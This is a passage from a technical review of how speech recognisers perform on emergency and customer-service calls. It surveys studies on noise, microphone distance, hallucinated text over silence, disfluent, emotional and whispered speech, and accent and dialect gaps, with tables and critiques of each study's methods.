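$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

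At 0 dB the two are equally strong. At −2 dB,

$$\frac{P_{\text{noise}}}{P_{\text{speech}}}=10^{2/10}\approx 1.6$$

so the noise has about 1.6 times the power of the speech. At 18 dB the speech has about 63 times the power of the noise.

The SNR is an average, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of noise. A minute of speech can have the same SNR with a slammed door as with a humming fan, but the door drowns out one word, while the fan makes every word slightly harder to hear.

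Most noise experiments mix clean speech with recorded noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They have the same strengths and limits as the experiments with simulated phone lines.

### Emergency dialogues in traffic, crowds and an ambulance

Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, used a speech synthesiser to read 99 invented German dialogues of about 1,670 words each. They mixed each dialogue with four kinds of noise at five levels and ran the resulting 1,980 recordings through six recognisers. Besides ordinary WER, they computed a medical WER that counts only errors on diagnoses, procedures and drugs.

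The table gives the regression estimates in percentage points. Each row shows how much the error rate rises, on average, when one thing changes from the baseline. The baseline is recapp, a commercial Swiss recogniser, in traffic noise at 18 dB.

| Change from the baseline | Added WER | Added medical WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper v3 Turbo instead of recapp | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Whisper v3 Medium | 3.9 | 4.0 |
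| Whisper v3 Large | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Vosk, an open-source recogniser | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| RescueSpeech | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Indoor chatter instead of traffic | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Inside an ambulance | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Large crowded hall, such as a station | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| SNR of 13 dB instead of 18 dB | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 dB | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 dB | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| −2 dB | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Noise raised WER only slightly down to 8 dB but sharply below 3 dB. The last step, from 3 dB to −2 dB, added about 13 points of WER, more than the difference between recapp and any of the three Whisper v3 models.

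Of the two crowd noises, chatter of the kind heard in a restaurant or a busy household added less than a point, while station-hall noise added eight. Moser and colleagues suggest that the density of the noise matters more than its resemblance to speech. Chatter has gaps in which the main voice comes through, but in a large hall, echoes, footsteps and machinery fill those gaps at many frequencies at once. Station noise also caused more serious mistakes, such as "intranasal" for "intravenous", whereas chatter mostly caused harmless changes such as "the patient" for "patient".

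This explanation is plausible, but the chatter came from a single BBC sound-effects file, and noise from a different restaurant might have caused more errors. The result also doesn't cover background noise that is one clear voice, such as from a kitchen television.

Adding up the rows gives a rough estimate for a combination. For Whisper v3 Turbo in a station hall at −2 dB, the error rate should be 2.6 + 7.9 + 19.6 = 30.1 points above the baseline. The true figure is probably higher, because the regression adds the same eight points for station noise at every level, although no noise should matter much at 18 dB.

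RescueSpeech did worst, although its developers had fine-tuned it on German rescue dialogues, of which they had only about 1.6 hours. The developers of recapp started from the same generation of Whisper but used several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German. Moser and colleagues think this difference in training data explains most of the gap, which seems right, though the two products may differ in other ways.

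An emergency centre can use these results to compare noises and recognisers, but not to predict its own error rate. The dialogues represent crews working at the scene, and the sound never passed through a phone channel. The synthetic speech doesn't include hesitation, crying or speakers turning away from the microphone. The medical vocabulary suits the study's purpose of filling in ambulance records, but it leaves out the everyday descriptions a caller is most likely to use, such as "collapsed", "no pulse" and "short of breath".

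### Crews in a simulated ambulance

Recordings of real voices in a noisy room provide a check on the tests with synthetic voices. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 40 recordings of training exercises in a laboratory fitted out like the back of an ambulance. Working crews treated a mannequin representing a sick child while a distraught parent added to the noise. A single microphone recorded everyone. Each exercise lasted about 11 minutes, and the exercises covered only three scenarios.

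The researchers marked every phrase in the human transcripts that belonged in one of 23 fields of a patient record, such as age, blood pressure or medication. A program then searched each machine transcript, around the same moment, for the best-matching run of the same number of words. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of extracted words that are right) and recall *R* (the share of true words that the program found):

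$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because the two phrases have the same length, *P* and *R* are nearly equal, and F1 is roughly the share of words transcribed correctly. Averaged over the fields, Google's medical conversation model scored 0.705, Microsoft's Azure 0.568, Amazon's medical model 0.564 and OpenAI's Whisper 0.545. For medication, which came up 457 times, even Google's model scored only 0.576. It had perfect scores for mental state and electrolytes, but mental state came up only once and electrolytes three times.

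Luo and colleagues sort the errors into three types:

| Type | Said | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (a different word) | cyanosis | diagnosis |
| | clonidine | Klonopin |
| Approximation (a similar-sounding word) | hypertension | hypotension |
| | hypoglycemia | hyperglycemia |
| Truncation (part of the word missing) | asystolic period | systolic period |
| | OPA (a device that keeps the airway open) | OP |

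Some of the smallest recognition errors are the most harmful. "Hypotension" differs from "hypertension" by a few letters and means the opposite. In one scenario, a four-year-old has swallowed clonidine, a blood-pressure drug whose name sounds like Klonopin, a brand of sedative.

Google's model did best on the clinical phrases but had the worst overall word error rate (WER), partly because it transcribed sounds such as "uh-uh" that the other three tended to leave out. The WERs are hard to use because the article gives values from 2.44 to 4.54 without a unit, and as percentages they would be implausibly low for systems that got so many drug names wrong.

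The exercises had no quiet version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of medical vocabulary or of several people talking at once. Two annotators checked some of the errors and blamed them on the noise and on people speaking quietly. The researchers chose the four products in April 2023, so current versions may well do better.

### When symptoms and whole conversations give different results

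*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (Jin, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes TeleEMS, an experimental system that picks out symptoms from emergency video calls. To choose a speech recogniser for it, the researchers wrote 40 short conversations, each with two symptoms. Four volunteers read them aloud into a phone, a pair of smart glasses and a professional microphone, which gave 480 recordings. Of the 12 recognisers tested, the small and medium versions of Whisper had the lowest word error rates (WER).

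The researchers then scored the symptoms separately. For some recognisers, including Google's medical model, the WER on symptoms was much lower than on the whole conversation. For others it was high even though the conversation as a whole was transcribed well. The gap also varied with the microphone. In one example, Google's default model transcribed everything correctly except the two symptoms: "shortness of breath" became "shown up of breath", and "ARDS", a form of lung failure, became "arts". A centre that picks a recogniser by overall WER could therefore choose one that is worse at transcribing symptoms.

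Jin and colleagues also measured how recognition errors affected the choice of treatment protocol. A program read each conversation and named the three protocols most likely to apply. The right protocol was among them in 76% of cases when the program had a perfect transcript, in 72 to 75% when it had a machine transcript, and in 90% when it received only the true symptoms, without the surrounding talk. Recognition errors thus lowered accuracy by at most four points, compared with the fourteen points lost when the program had to find the symptoms in the conversation itself. When GPT-4o, a general language model, extracted the symptoms from the machine transcripts, the program's accuracy rose to between 86 and 88%.

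There were only 42 cases, and a script read into a nearby microphone is easier to transcribe than a real call. With worse transcripts, recognition errors would probably account for more of the loss.

### Distance from the phone

A caller who puts the phone on the floor to start chest compressions lowers the SNR without any change in the noise. In open air, the sound that reaches a microphone weakens by 6 dB each time its distance from the mouth doubles. Moving the phone from 5 centimetres to 1.6 metres is five doublings:

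$$20\log_{10}\frac{160}{5}\approx 30\ \text{dB}$$

The television stays about as loud at the phone as before, so an SNR of 25 dB would drop to about −5 dB. Speakerphone mode turns up the microphone, but that amplifies the voice and the television equally. The loss is smaller in a real kitchen because the walls reflect some of the voice back, though those reflections arrive late and blur one sound into the next.

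BERSt, a public set of 4,526 clips, shows the effect on actual phones. For *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues had 98 actors record themselves at home with a smartphone in 19 positions, including in a pocket, in a bag and behind a wall. The table shows WER in per cent for five recognisers:

| Recogniser | Near the body | 1–2 metres | Across the room | Outside the room |
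|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 22.4 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 45.3 |
| Whisper medium | 24.9 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 45.1 |
| FastConformer | 33.7 | 38.9 | 44.4 | 53.4 |
| QuartzNet | 54.7 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 65.3 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 92.9 |

Every recogniser got worse each time the microphone moved farther from the speaker. The Whisper models got only two to four points worse when it moved from the body to one or two metres away, about where a phone on the floor would be, but ten or more points worse when it moved to the wall.

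The error rates are high for several reasons besides distance. The actors spoke nonsense such as "hungry action hippos fruit", which removes the context that normally helps a recogniser, and they shouted many of the phrases. In some recordings near the body, a hand, pocket or bag covered the microphone. On calm, unshouted speech near the body, Whisper turbo's WER was 17.9%. The figures for the greatest distance may be too low, because Tuttösí and colleagues removed clips in which the phone picked up no discernible speech. The actors also recorded through an app rather than a call, so the sound did not pass through a call's codec or network.

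### Text where nobody spoke

Emergency calls contain stretches without speech, for instance while a caller goes to check on someone, and customer-service recordings may contain minutes of hold music. The correct transcript of such a stretch is empty, but speech recognisers often output text anyway.

When the audio contains no words, the recogniser relies mostly on the language patterns it learned in training. The correct output is an empty transcript, but developers usually cut training recordings to the parts with speech, so few training examples have empty transcripts.

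Word error rate (WER) can't measure how often a system transcribes words when nobody is speaking, because its formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers instead count how often the system outputs any text, as in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) report the largest such count in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They ran 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds through Whisper large-v3, which produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the output and "thanks for watching" another tenth. A less common output was "subtitles by the Amara.org community", which suggests that the training data included online video subtitles. In a smaller set of clips cut to fixed lengths, the rate was 52% at one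 second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds, the longest stretch Whisper processes at once.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found much higher rates for the same model, Whisper large-v3. It produced words on 62% of 42 clips of quiet room sound, 90% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sound and 97% of 600 clips of music. One likely reason is that Barański and colleagues ran OpenAI's own program with most of its default checks, some of which suppress text when the model calculates that speech is unlikely. Zolkepli ran the model without some of those checks. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the model produced output on every clip in all three groups.

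The rate for real hold music could be higher or lower than the music figure. Barański and colleagues left music out because the labels couldn't reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs, so some of the text in Zolkepli's test may be sung lyrics. The music also hadn't passed through a phone line, where a codec designed for one voice would distort it.

The evidence from real phone calls is less precise. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of nuisance calls, recorded more than 200,000 calls to US phone numbers set up for the purpose. Only about a quarter of those that lasted at least five seconds contained any detectable voice. In Whisper turbo's transcripts of recordings that were less than a quarter speech, "thank" was by far the most common word, followed by "beep". The researchers excluded these recordings from their analysis of what the callers said. Companies that measure customer satisfaction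 by counting polite words in transcripts might also want to exclude such calls.

Hallucination also occurs in the middle of real speech, and in recognisers other than Whisper. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 short clips from companies' earnings calls. On average, 31% of the transcripts contained words with no counterpart in the audio. The rate ranged from 21% for a modified Whisper to 44% for Whisper large-v2, with three NVIDIA models in between. These rates are far higher than in normal use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from the same collection for the two most obvious signs, endless repetition and words over silence, and found them in 0.39% of the clips.

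The invented words in *HALAS* were mostly short, such as "you", "okay", "thank you" and "yes". Even words this short can matter, because a voice agent that has just asked whether to cancel a card may act on a "yes" that nobody said. A language model that graded the errors rated more than a quarter as seriously misleading, even for the recognisers whose errors were mildest. Some errors occurred in transcripts with a WER of only about 6%, so a low WER doesn't rule them out.

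### Settings and retraining that reduce it

In another part of their 2025 experiments, Barański and colleagues took 80 sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added everyday sounds before or after them. They then compared several remedies. This table covers the recordings in which the sounds did not overlap the speech:

| Remedy | Recordings with a detected hallucination | WER |
|---|---|---|
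| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC voice activity detection | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice activity detection | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Delete repetitions and known phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then delete repetitions and known phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

Without a remedy, Whisper made more errors than there were words in the sentences. Removing the non-speech before recognition was the most effective single step, but the result depended heavily on the speech detector. The word error rate (WER) fell to 8% with Silero but only to 68% with WebRTC, which is also widely used.

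The zero hallucination results for deleting phrases mean little, because the researchers detected hallucinations by looking for repetitions and for phrases on the same list. Word error rate (WER) is the fairer measure. The list also omits "thank you", the most common hallucination, because real people say it too.

Two Whisper settings affected hallucinations. One is beam size, the number of candidate transcripts the program considers at once. Raising it from one to three increased the share of recordings with hallucinations from 19.5% to 28%. The other is the silence threshold, which lets the program skip long silences. Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, tested the threshold on about ten hours of poetry readings and discussions. With default settings, Whisper turbo added 1,601 words or fragments after the recordings had ended. With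 word timestamps switched on and the threshold at 0.1 or 0.5 seconds, it added none, and the WER fell from 11.2% to 9.5%.

OpenAI's own program has further checks, such as one that suppresses text when the model rates speech as unlikely. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, software that companies use to run models for many users at once, lacks that check and several others. A company can therefore lose these checks by moving the same model to vLLM, which is faster.

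Voice activity detection also makes mistakes. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), a version of Silero classified only 61% of clips correctly in a test set of environmental sounds. Any noise the detector lets through still reaches the recogniser. A stricter detector could stop more noise, but it may also discard whispered speech from a caller. The experiment with 80 clear sentences could not show whether this happens.

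Changing the model deals with the cause more directly. By adjusting Whisper large-v3's internal signals while it runs, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Zolkepli's comparison shows how such a change can go wrong:

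| | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version of Whisper turbo | Zolkepli's retrained large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written over quiet room sound | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Words written over real recordings without a voice | 99.9% | 8.5% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases transcribed correctly | 69.8% | 41.1% | 82.7% |

The developers of the Malay version had included non-speech audio in its training. It learned to return no text, but did so too often. It missed most of the phrases that a voice actually said, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated the same words, as frightened callers often do.

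Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech audio and recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so that the training data covered "thank you for watching" both as a mistake and as real speech. The retrained model transcribed more of the spoken phrases than the original, though this was probably helped by the test phrases coming from the same speech synthesisers as the training phrases. It still produced words for almost half of the real recordings that contained no voice. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from 0.31 to 0.40, which makes it a poor choice for a centre that takes calls in many of those languages.

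## Studies of spontaneous, distressed and accented speech

Unlike someone reading aloud, a caller usually starts a sentence without knowing how it will end. Callers may begin a sentence twice, say "um" while trying to remember a house number, break off in the middle of a word, or answer questions with a single word such as "yes", "no" or "fifty". They may also talk over the dispatcher and run their words together because they are in a hurry.

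Restarts break the word order that a speech recogniser uses to predict words, and hurried or slurred speech gives it less sound to analyse. When two people talk at once, each voice masks the other. A one-word answer has no neighbouring words to help distinguish "fifty" from "fifteen".

In the doctoral thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) measured how error rates change with utterance length. On conversations recorded in a laboratory, wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser trained on audiobooks, had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on the longest ones, of about thirty words or more. On television dialogue, the figures were 73.3% and 38.8%. Three other recognisers, including a version of Whisper, also had higher WERs on shorter utterances. Short utterances provide less context, and people also tend to mumble their shortest answers, which probably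 adds to the errors.

### Human error rates on phone conversations

The best-known recordings of unplanned phone speech are Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a general topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft researchers reported that their recogniser made very slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on both sets. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rate looked too high, and in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) they had a more careful team transcribe the same calls.

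| WER in per cent | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's three transcribers, after a check by a fourth | 5.1 to 5.6 | 6.8 to 7.8 |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft had used its standard commercial process, in which one person transcribes and a second corrects, working on each snippet of a call separately. IBM's supplier chose transcribers based on their past work. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, estimate that the IBM team listened 12 to 18 times in total and note that it could hear the whole conversation. That may explain why the IBM team did so much better on CallHome, where relatives refer to people and events that outsiders don't know.

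The familiar human word error rate of 5 to 6% on Switchboard depends on the kind of call and how much effort transcribers put in. Switchboard calls are between strangers, and the figure doesn't hold even for calls between relatives. Emergency and customer-service calls differ further because callers may be reporting a fire or spelling an email address. A dispatcher also hears the caller only once, while a transcriber can replay a recording a dozen times.

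Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022), in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews*, complain that the public sometimes took the Switchboard figure for a general human error rate. They had three historians correct the same machine transcripts of ten hours of interviews, mostly with older people. The historians' versions differed by 8.7% on average. Starting from the same draft probably made them agree more, because an error that all three overlooked doesn't count as a difference. The best recogniser in the study had a WER of 15.6% on these interviews and 23.9% on older, noisier ones.

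Saon and colleagues also saw a problem in Switchboard's choice of speakers. Of the 40 test speakers, 36 appear in the training recordings, so a recogniser could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that their recogniser did better on these 36, with a WER of 5.9% against 7.5% for the other four. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap (6.0% against 7.7%), so the other four were apparently just harder to understand.

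Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe were generally hard for the recogniser too. The clearest exceptions were two people in CallHome who spoke briefly on someone else's end of the line. The recogniser treated each end of the line as one speaker, and its word error rates for these two were 37.5% and 64.7%. A relative who calls out an answer from across the room during a call is in the same position.

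Stolcke and Droppo also found that the machine mistook hesitations for acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" far more often than people did. It made this mistake 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for the transcribers. People hardly ever confuse the two because speakers use "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person continue.

### Which errors a current recogniser makes

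Linguists at the University of York published two studies in November 2026 that examine, one at a time, the errors made by CrisperWhisper, a current recogniser designed to write down every "um". Both studies use about five minutes of conversation from each of the thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester.

Harrington and colleagues counted 1,341 errors, affecting about a tenth of the transcripts. Substitutions made up 59% of them, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. Around 30% of the deletions fell at a filler, repetition or restart, where a missing word often does no harm. Other deletions were more serious, including one where the recogniser skipped eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words.

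The three researchers judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning. This figure overstates the severity of the errors because it includes even small shifts, such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". About half of the substitutions also made no sense in context, as when "You support Leicester" became "You sport less time". Readers can at least tell that something is wrong in such cases.

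Of the substitutions, 26.5% fit the sentence and sounded like what the man said but meant something else, and these are the errors to worry about. For example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". In seventeen places, the recogniser replaced one pronoun with another in an otherwise correct passage, such as "both of us" with "both of you". On an emergency call, the same error could make the transcript wrong about who is hurt.

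These counts may be slightly low. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the machine's, and they report that they kept overlooking errors in the early rounds despite their training in phonetics.

### Which features of speech raise the error rate

Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, looked at why the recogniser transcribed some of these men much more accurately than others. WER ranged from 3.1% to 32.4% across the thirteen men, but it was between 6% and 8.5% for nine of them.

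The number of disfluencies explained little of this. Adeep (all names are pseudonyms) had the most, 111 in five minutes, and his transcript was about average. Most of his disfluencies were filled pauses ("uh" and "um"). CrisperWhisper got 93% of filled pauses right, compared with 73 to 78% of repeated or abandoned phrases and 30 to 56% of repeated or broken-off words. Matthew, who had the second-highest count, mostly repeated or broke off single words, and he had the worst transcript. Halim did this about as often, but his transcript was not unusually bad.

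Speaking fast wasn't enough to cause errors either. Nihal spoke 5.7 syllables a second and had the best transcript. He articulated very precisely, so his speech was complete despite its speed. Matthew spoke only slightly faster, at 6.0 syllables a second, but moved his tongue and lips so little that many sounds were not fully formed. Andy, the only other man with markedly slack articulation, had a WER above 14%.

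Wormald and Harrington conclude that the recogniser did badly on Matthew's speech because both his words and his sentences were incomplete, which left it with poor sound and poor context at once. That explanation agrees with how recognisers combine sound with the likelihood of each word, but it rests on one extreme speaker, and a single researcher rated the articulation. The 93% for filled pauses also applies to a recogniser built to keep them, while many products leave them out on purpose.

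### Slips of the tongue

People say the wrong word, or garble the right one, about once or twice a minute. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran 5,300 such slips from podcasts through WhisperX, a program that adds speech detection and word timing to Whisper. They counted a transcript as accurate if it contained either the word the speaker said or the one the speaker meant.

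| | Mispronounced word | Wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript has the intended word | 81% | 43% |
| Transcript has the word as spoken | 2% | 31% |
| Transcript has neither | 17% | 26% |

A recogniser can usually recover a mispronounced word because it still sounds like the intended one. If a speaker says "username" instead of "password", however, the recogniser can't recover "password" from the sound.

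Speakers' self-corrections helped with mispronunciations but had mixed results with wrong words. When speakers corrected a wrong word, the transcripts contained the intended word more often than when they didn't, by 11 percentage points, but also contained neither word more often, by 13 points. Alderete and colleagues suggest that the slip and its correction compete because the recogniser cannot identify which word the speaker intended. The same competition arises when a caller says "Mill Road, sorry, Mill Street".

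The intended word appeared in the transcript 43 points more often when the speaker broke off a wrong word halfway than when they completed it, presumably because a fragment such as "mov-" constrains the recogniser less than the whole word "movie" does. This seems to contradict the York result, where broken-off words were the hardest, but the two teams scored different things. Wormald and Harrington checked whether the transcript reproduced the fragment, while Alderete and colleagues checked whether it contained the intended word, which is closer to what a dispatcher needs.

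The podcasts were professionally produced. The team had no full reference transcripts, so they couldn't determine how much worse WhisperX does on slips than on ordinary words. The program that sorted the results was right only 85% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little.

Scoring transcripts against what people meant to say, rather than what they said, can change which product looks best. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested a setting of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe that removes fillers, repeats and self-corrections. The setting cut WER from 6.9% to 3.9% when scored against the script the speaker was reading, but raised it from 3.7% to 4.6% when scored against what the speaker actually said. Cleaned-up text is pleasant to read, but if a caller says "he took two, no, twelve tablets", a program that removes self-corrections has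 to choose which number to keep and may choose the wrong one.

### Does emotion raise the error rate?

Research papers often state as fact that emotional speech is harder to transcribe. The evidence is good for shouting. In the smartphone recordings by Tuttösí and colleagues, Whisper turbo had a WER of 37.4% on shouted phrases and 23.3% on the rest. Whisper medium did about as badly, and the WER of two older recognisers was 33 points higher on shouted phrases. The actors shouted the same phrases they spoke, so the wording can't explain the difference.

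Results on the effect of emotion itself conflict. Tuttösí and colleagues asked their actors to portray seven emotions, and Li compared emotions in the laboratory conversations and the television dialogue. The table shows WER in per cent.

| Emotion | Nonsense phrases on a smartphone (Tuttösí and colleagues, Whisper turbo) | Laboratory conversations (Li) | Television dialogue (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
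| Neutral | 22.3 | 36.3 | 58.3 |
| Disgust | 23.3 | | 53.4 |
| Anger | 26.0 | 22.8 | 52.7 |
| Joy | 30.2 | 38.9 | 59.9 |
| Surprise | 32.9 | | 65.3 |
| Fear | 34.1 | | 58.6 |
| Sadness | 39.1 | 29.5 | 52.9 |

Neutral speech was the easiest to recognize in the first column. In Li's conversations, angry and sad speech were both easier to recognize than neutral speech, angry speech by a wide margin.

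Li attributes these differences to utterance length. Neutral utterances in these recordings were often short, and short utterances have high error rates whatever the speaker feels. In the laboratory conversations, 60.5% of neutral utterances had ten words or fewer, compared with 44.8% of angry ones. The television dialogue fits this explanation quite well, because surprise had both the highest share of short utterances (82.8%) and the highest WER. Fear doesn't fit, since fearful utterances were about as long as sad ones but had a WER nearly six points higher.

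It is possible to estimate roughly how much length explains. In the laboratory conversations, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of about 46% on short utterances and 29% on longer ones. If nothing but length mattered, neutral speech should be worse than angry speech by

$$(0.605-0.448)\times(46-29)\approx 2.7\ \text{points}$$

The actual gap was 13.5 points. The estimate is crude because it puts everything up to ten words in a single band, and the neutral group may contain more one-word answers than the angry group. Still, length seems to explain only part of the gap. Angry people may also speak more loudly or choose words that are easier to recognise.

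Tuttösí and colleagues avoided both problems by having actors speak the same nonsense phrases in every emotion, so their result is better evidence that an emotional voice alone can raise the error rate. The result also depends heavily on how the actors performed each emotion. Listeners who cleaned up the recordings noticed that the actors had played sadness as loud sobbing, which was easy to mistake for joy or anger. Both Whisper models had their highest error rates on the sobbing, while the three other recognisers did worse on fear and surprise. Nobody has yet checked whether the recordings convey the emotions the actors intended.

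Synthetic voices seem to offer a cleaner test. In *ASR for Affective Speech*, Wu and Lee (2026) used three speech synthesisers to generate audiobook sentences in five emotional styles. The recogniser Qwen2-Audio had a WER of about 1.6% on the original human readings and 3.7%, 6.5% and 9.4% on the three synthetic versions. They attributed the increase to emotion because the synthetic audio scored well on an automatic quality rating.

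That conclusion is hard to accept because Wu and Lee don't report error rates by style. One of the five styles was neutral, and comparing it with the other four would have separated the effect of emotion from that of synthesis. The synthesiser with the highest WER also produced speech that scored as weakly aroused on their own measure, and it may simply have skipped or repeated words.

A centre can expect more errors when callers shout, and probably when they sob. "Emotional" is too broad a category to predict errors, particularly as the speakers in all these recordings were performers or machines rather than people in real distress.

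### Whispered calls

A caller hiding from a burglar or a violent partner may whisper. Whispered speech lacks the vocal fold vibration found in nearly all the speech used to train recognisers.

Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven streaming systems in October and November 2026. On 16 messages whispered by one person, Zoom Scribe, two AssemblyAI models and Qwen3-ASR, an open model the researchers ran themselves, each left out between 26% and 32% of the words. The other seven systems left out at most 3%. The researchers then repeated the test with an existing set of studio recordings in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. The table gives WER in per cent for some of the systems.

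| System | One person, whispered | 107 people, normal voice | 107 people, whispered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 46.6 | 1.1 | 32.0 |
| Zoom Scribe | 34.7 | 0.9 | 25.0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 30.5 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because Zoom's system and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate (7.4% and 7.3%) when the first speaker talked normally in a quiet room. The larger test separates the two groups less clearly, since the Whisper model missed more words than AssemblyAI's models, but whispered speech still barely affected the best systems' accuracy.

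Both AssemblyAI models also cut off at least the last three words in 4 of the 16 messages. If a caller ends with the flat number, the dispatcher may not realise that the caller gave one.

Voice activity detection is one cause of missing words. Relaxing the speech detector in front of the researchers' installation of Qwen3-ASR cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Speech detection also made Whisper less accurate. Its WER on the whispered messages rose from 10.1% with all the audio to 51.4% when the detector Silero first removed whatever it classed as silence. Lowering Silero's threshold helped only a little. On the 107 speakers, adding Silero raised the WER from 11.5% to 38.3%.

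Silero almost eliminated invented text in the experiment by Barański and colleagues, but it classed only 37% of the whispered audio as speech. Another detector, TEN, classed 79% of it as speech, and the WER on the 16 messages was 10.7% with TEN. But TEN also let through more background talk, and Whisper still wrote something for two of ten clips in which nobody spoke, compared with none when Silero did the filtering. A centre needs to test its detector on both whispers and silence, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

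Speech-detection settings don't account for all the missed words. Zoom's system and AssemblyAI's models still missed 21 to 26% of whispered words when the settings that decide when a speaker has finished were turned off or relaxed. Both companies run their systems on their own servers, so outsiders can't tell whether a hidden detector or the recogniser itself drops the words.

The whispers were recorded in a quiet room and a studio, not over the phone. A whisper is all hiss, and a narrowband call removes its higher frequencies, so results on calls could well be worse. The researchers work for a dictation software company that is developing its own recogniser, but they have released their own recordings and all the transcripts for others to check.

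### Accent, dialect, age and speech disability

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested four commercial recognisers on English speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. They traced errors to particular features of pronunciation, above all vowels. For example, some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, but many people in the western United States no longer do. Differences in pronunciation were associated with gaps in error rates between ethnic groups, and the effect was strongest for African American speakers in all four systems. An earlier study, cited in the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), found that commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English as for white speakers. The products have changed since then, so the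 ratio may be different now.

Dialect gaps can be much larger outside English. Mansoor and colleagues tested their eleven systems on 20 clips of Emirati Arabic, and with default settings every system had a WER between about 49% and 62%. All of them also had difficulty with Saudi Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors are probably correct words spelled differently, but a call centre in Dubai would still be unwise to rely on the transcripts.

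The same team tested messages containing two languages, as a bilingual caller's might. They joined English clips to clips in other languages and set each system to English only. Gemini, Whisper and Deepgram's Nova-3 lost the other language in 86 to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33 to 46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe rarely lost either language under any setting. These recordings don't imitate real callers, who switch languages mid-sentence and in one voice, but the language setting should clearly be checked before a call.

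*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier work on age. Recognisers did worst on children, then teenagers, then older adults, and did best on other adults, though one study found no effect of age. This matters for emergency centres because children and many older people call them.

The evidence on gender is less consistent. According to the same summary, most studies that found a gap found more errors for women. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), a newer comparison, found similar error rates for men and women in three sets of recordings, and neither group had consistently more errors across models. However, it covers recognisers that transcribe individual speech sounds and use less context than the ones phone services run, so it doesn't overturn the older results on words.

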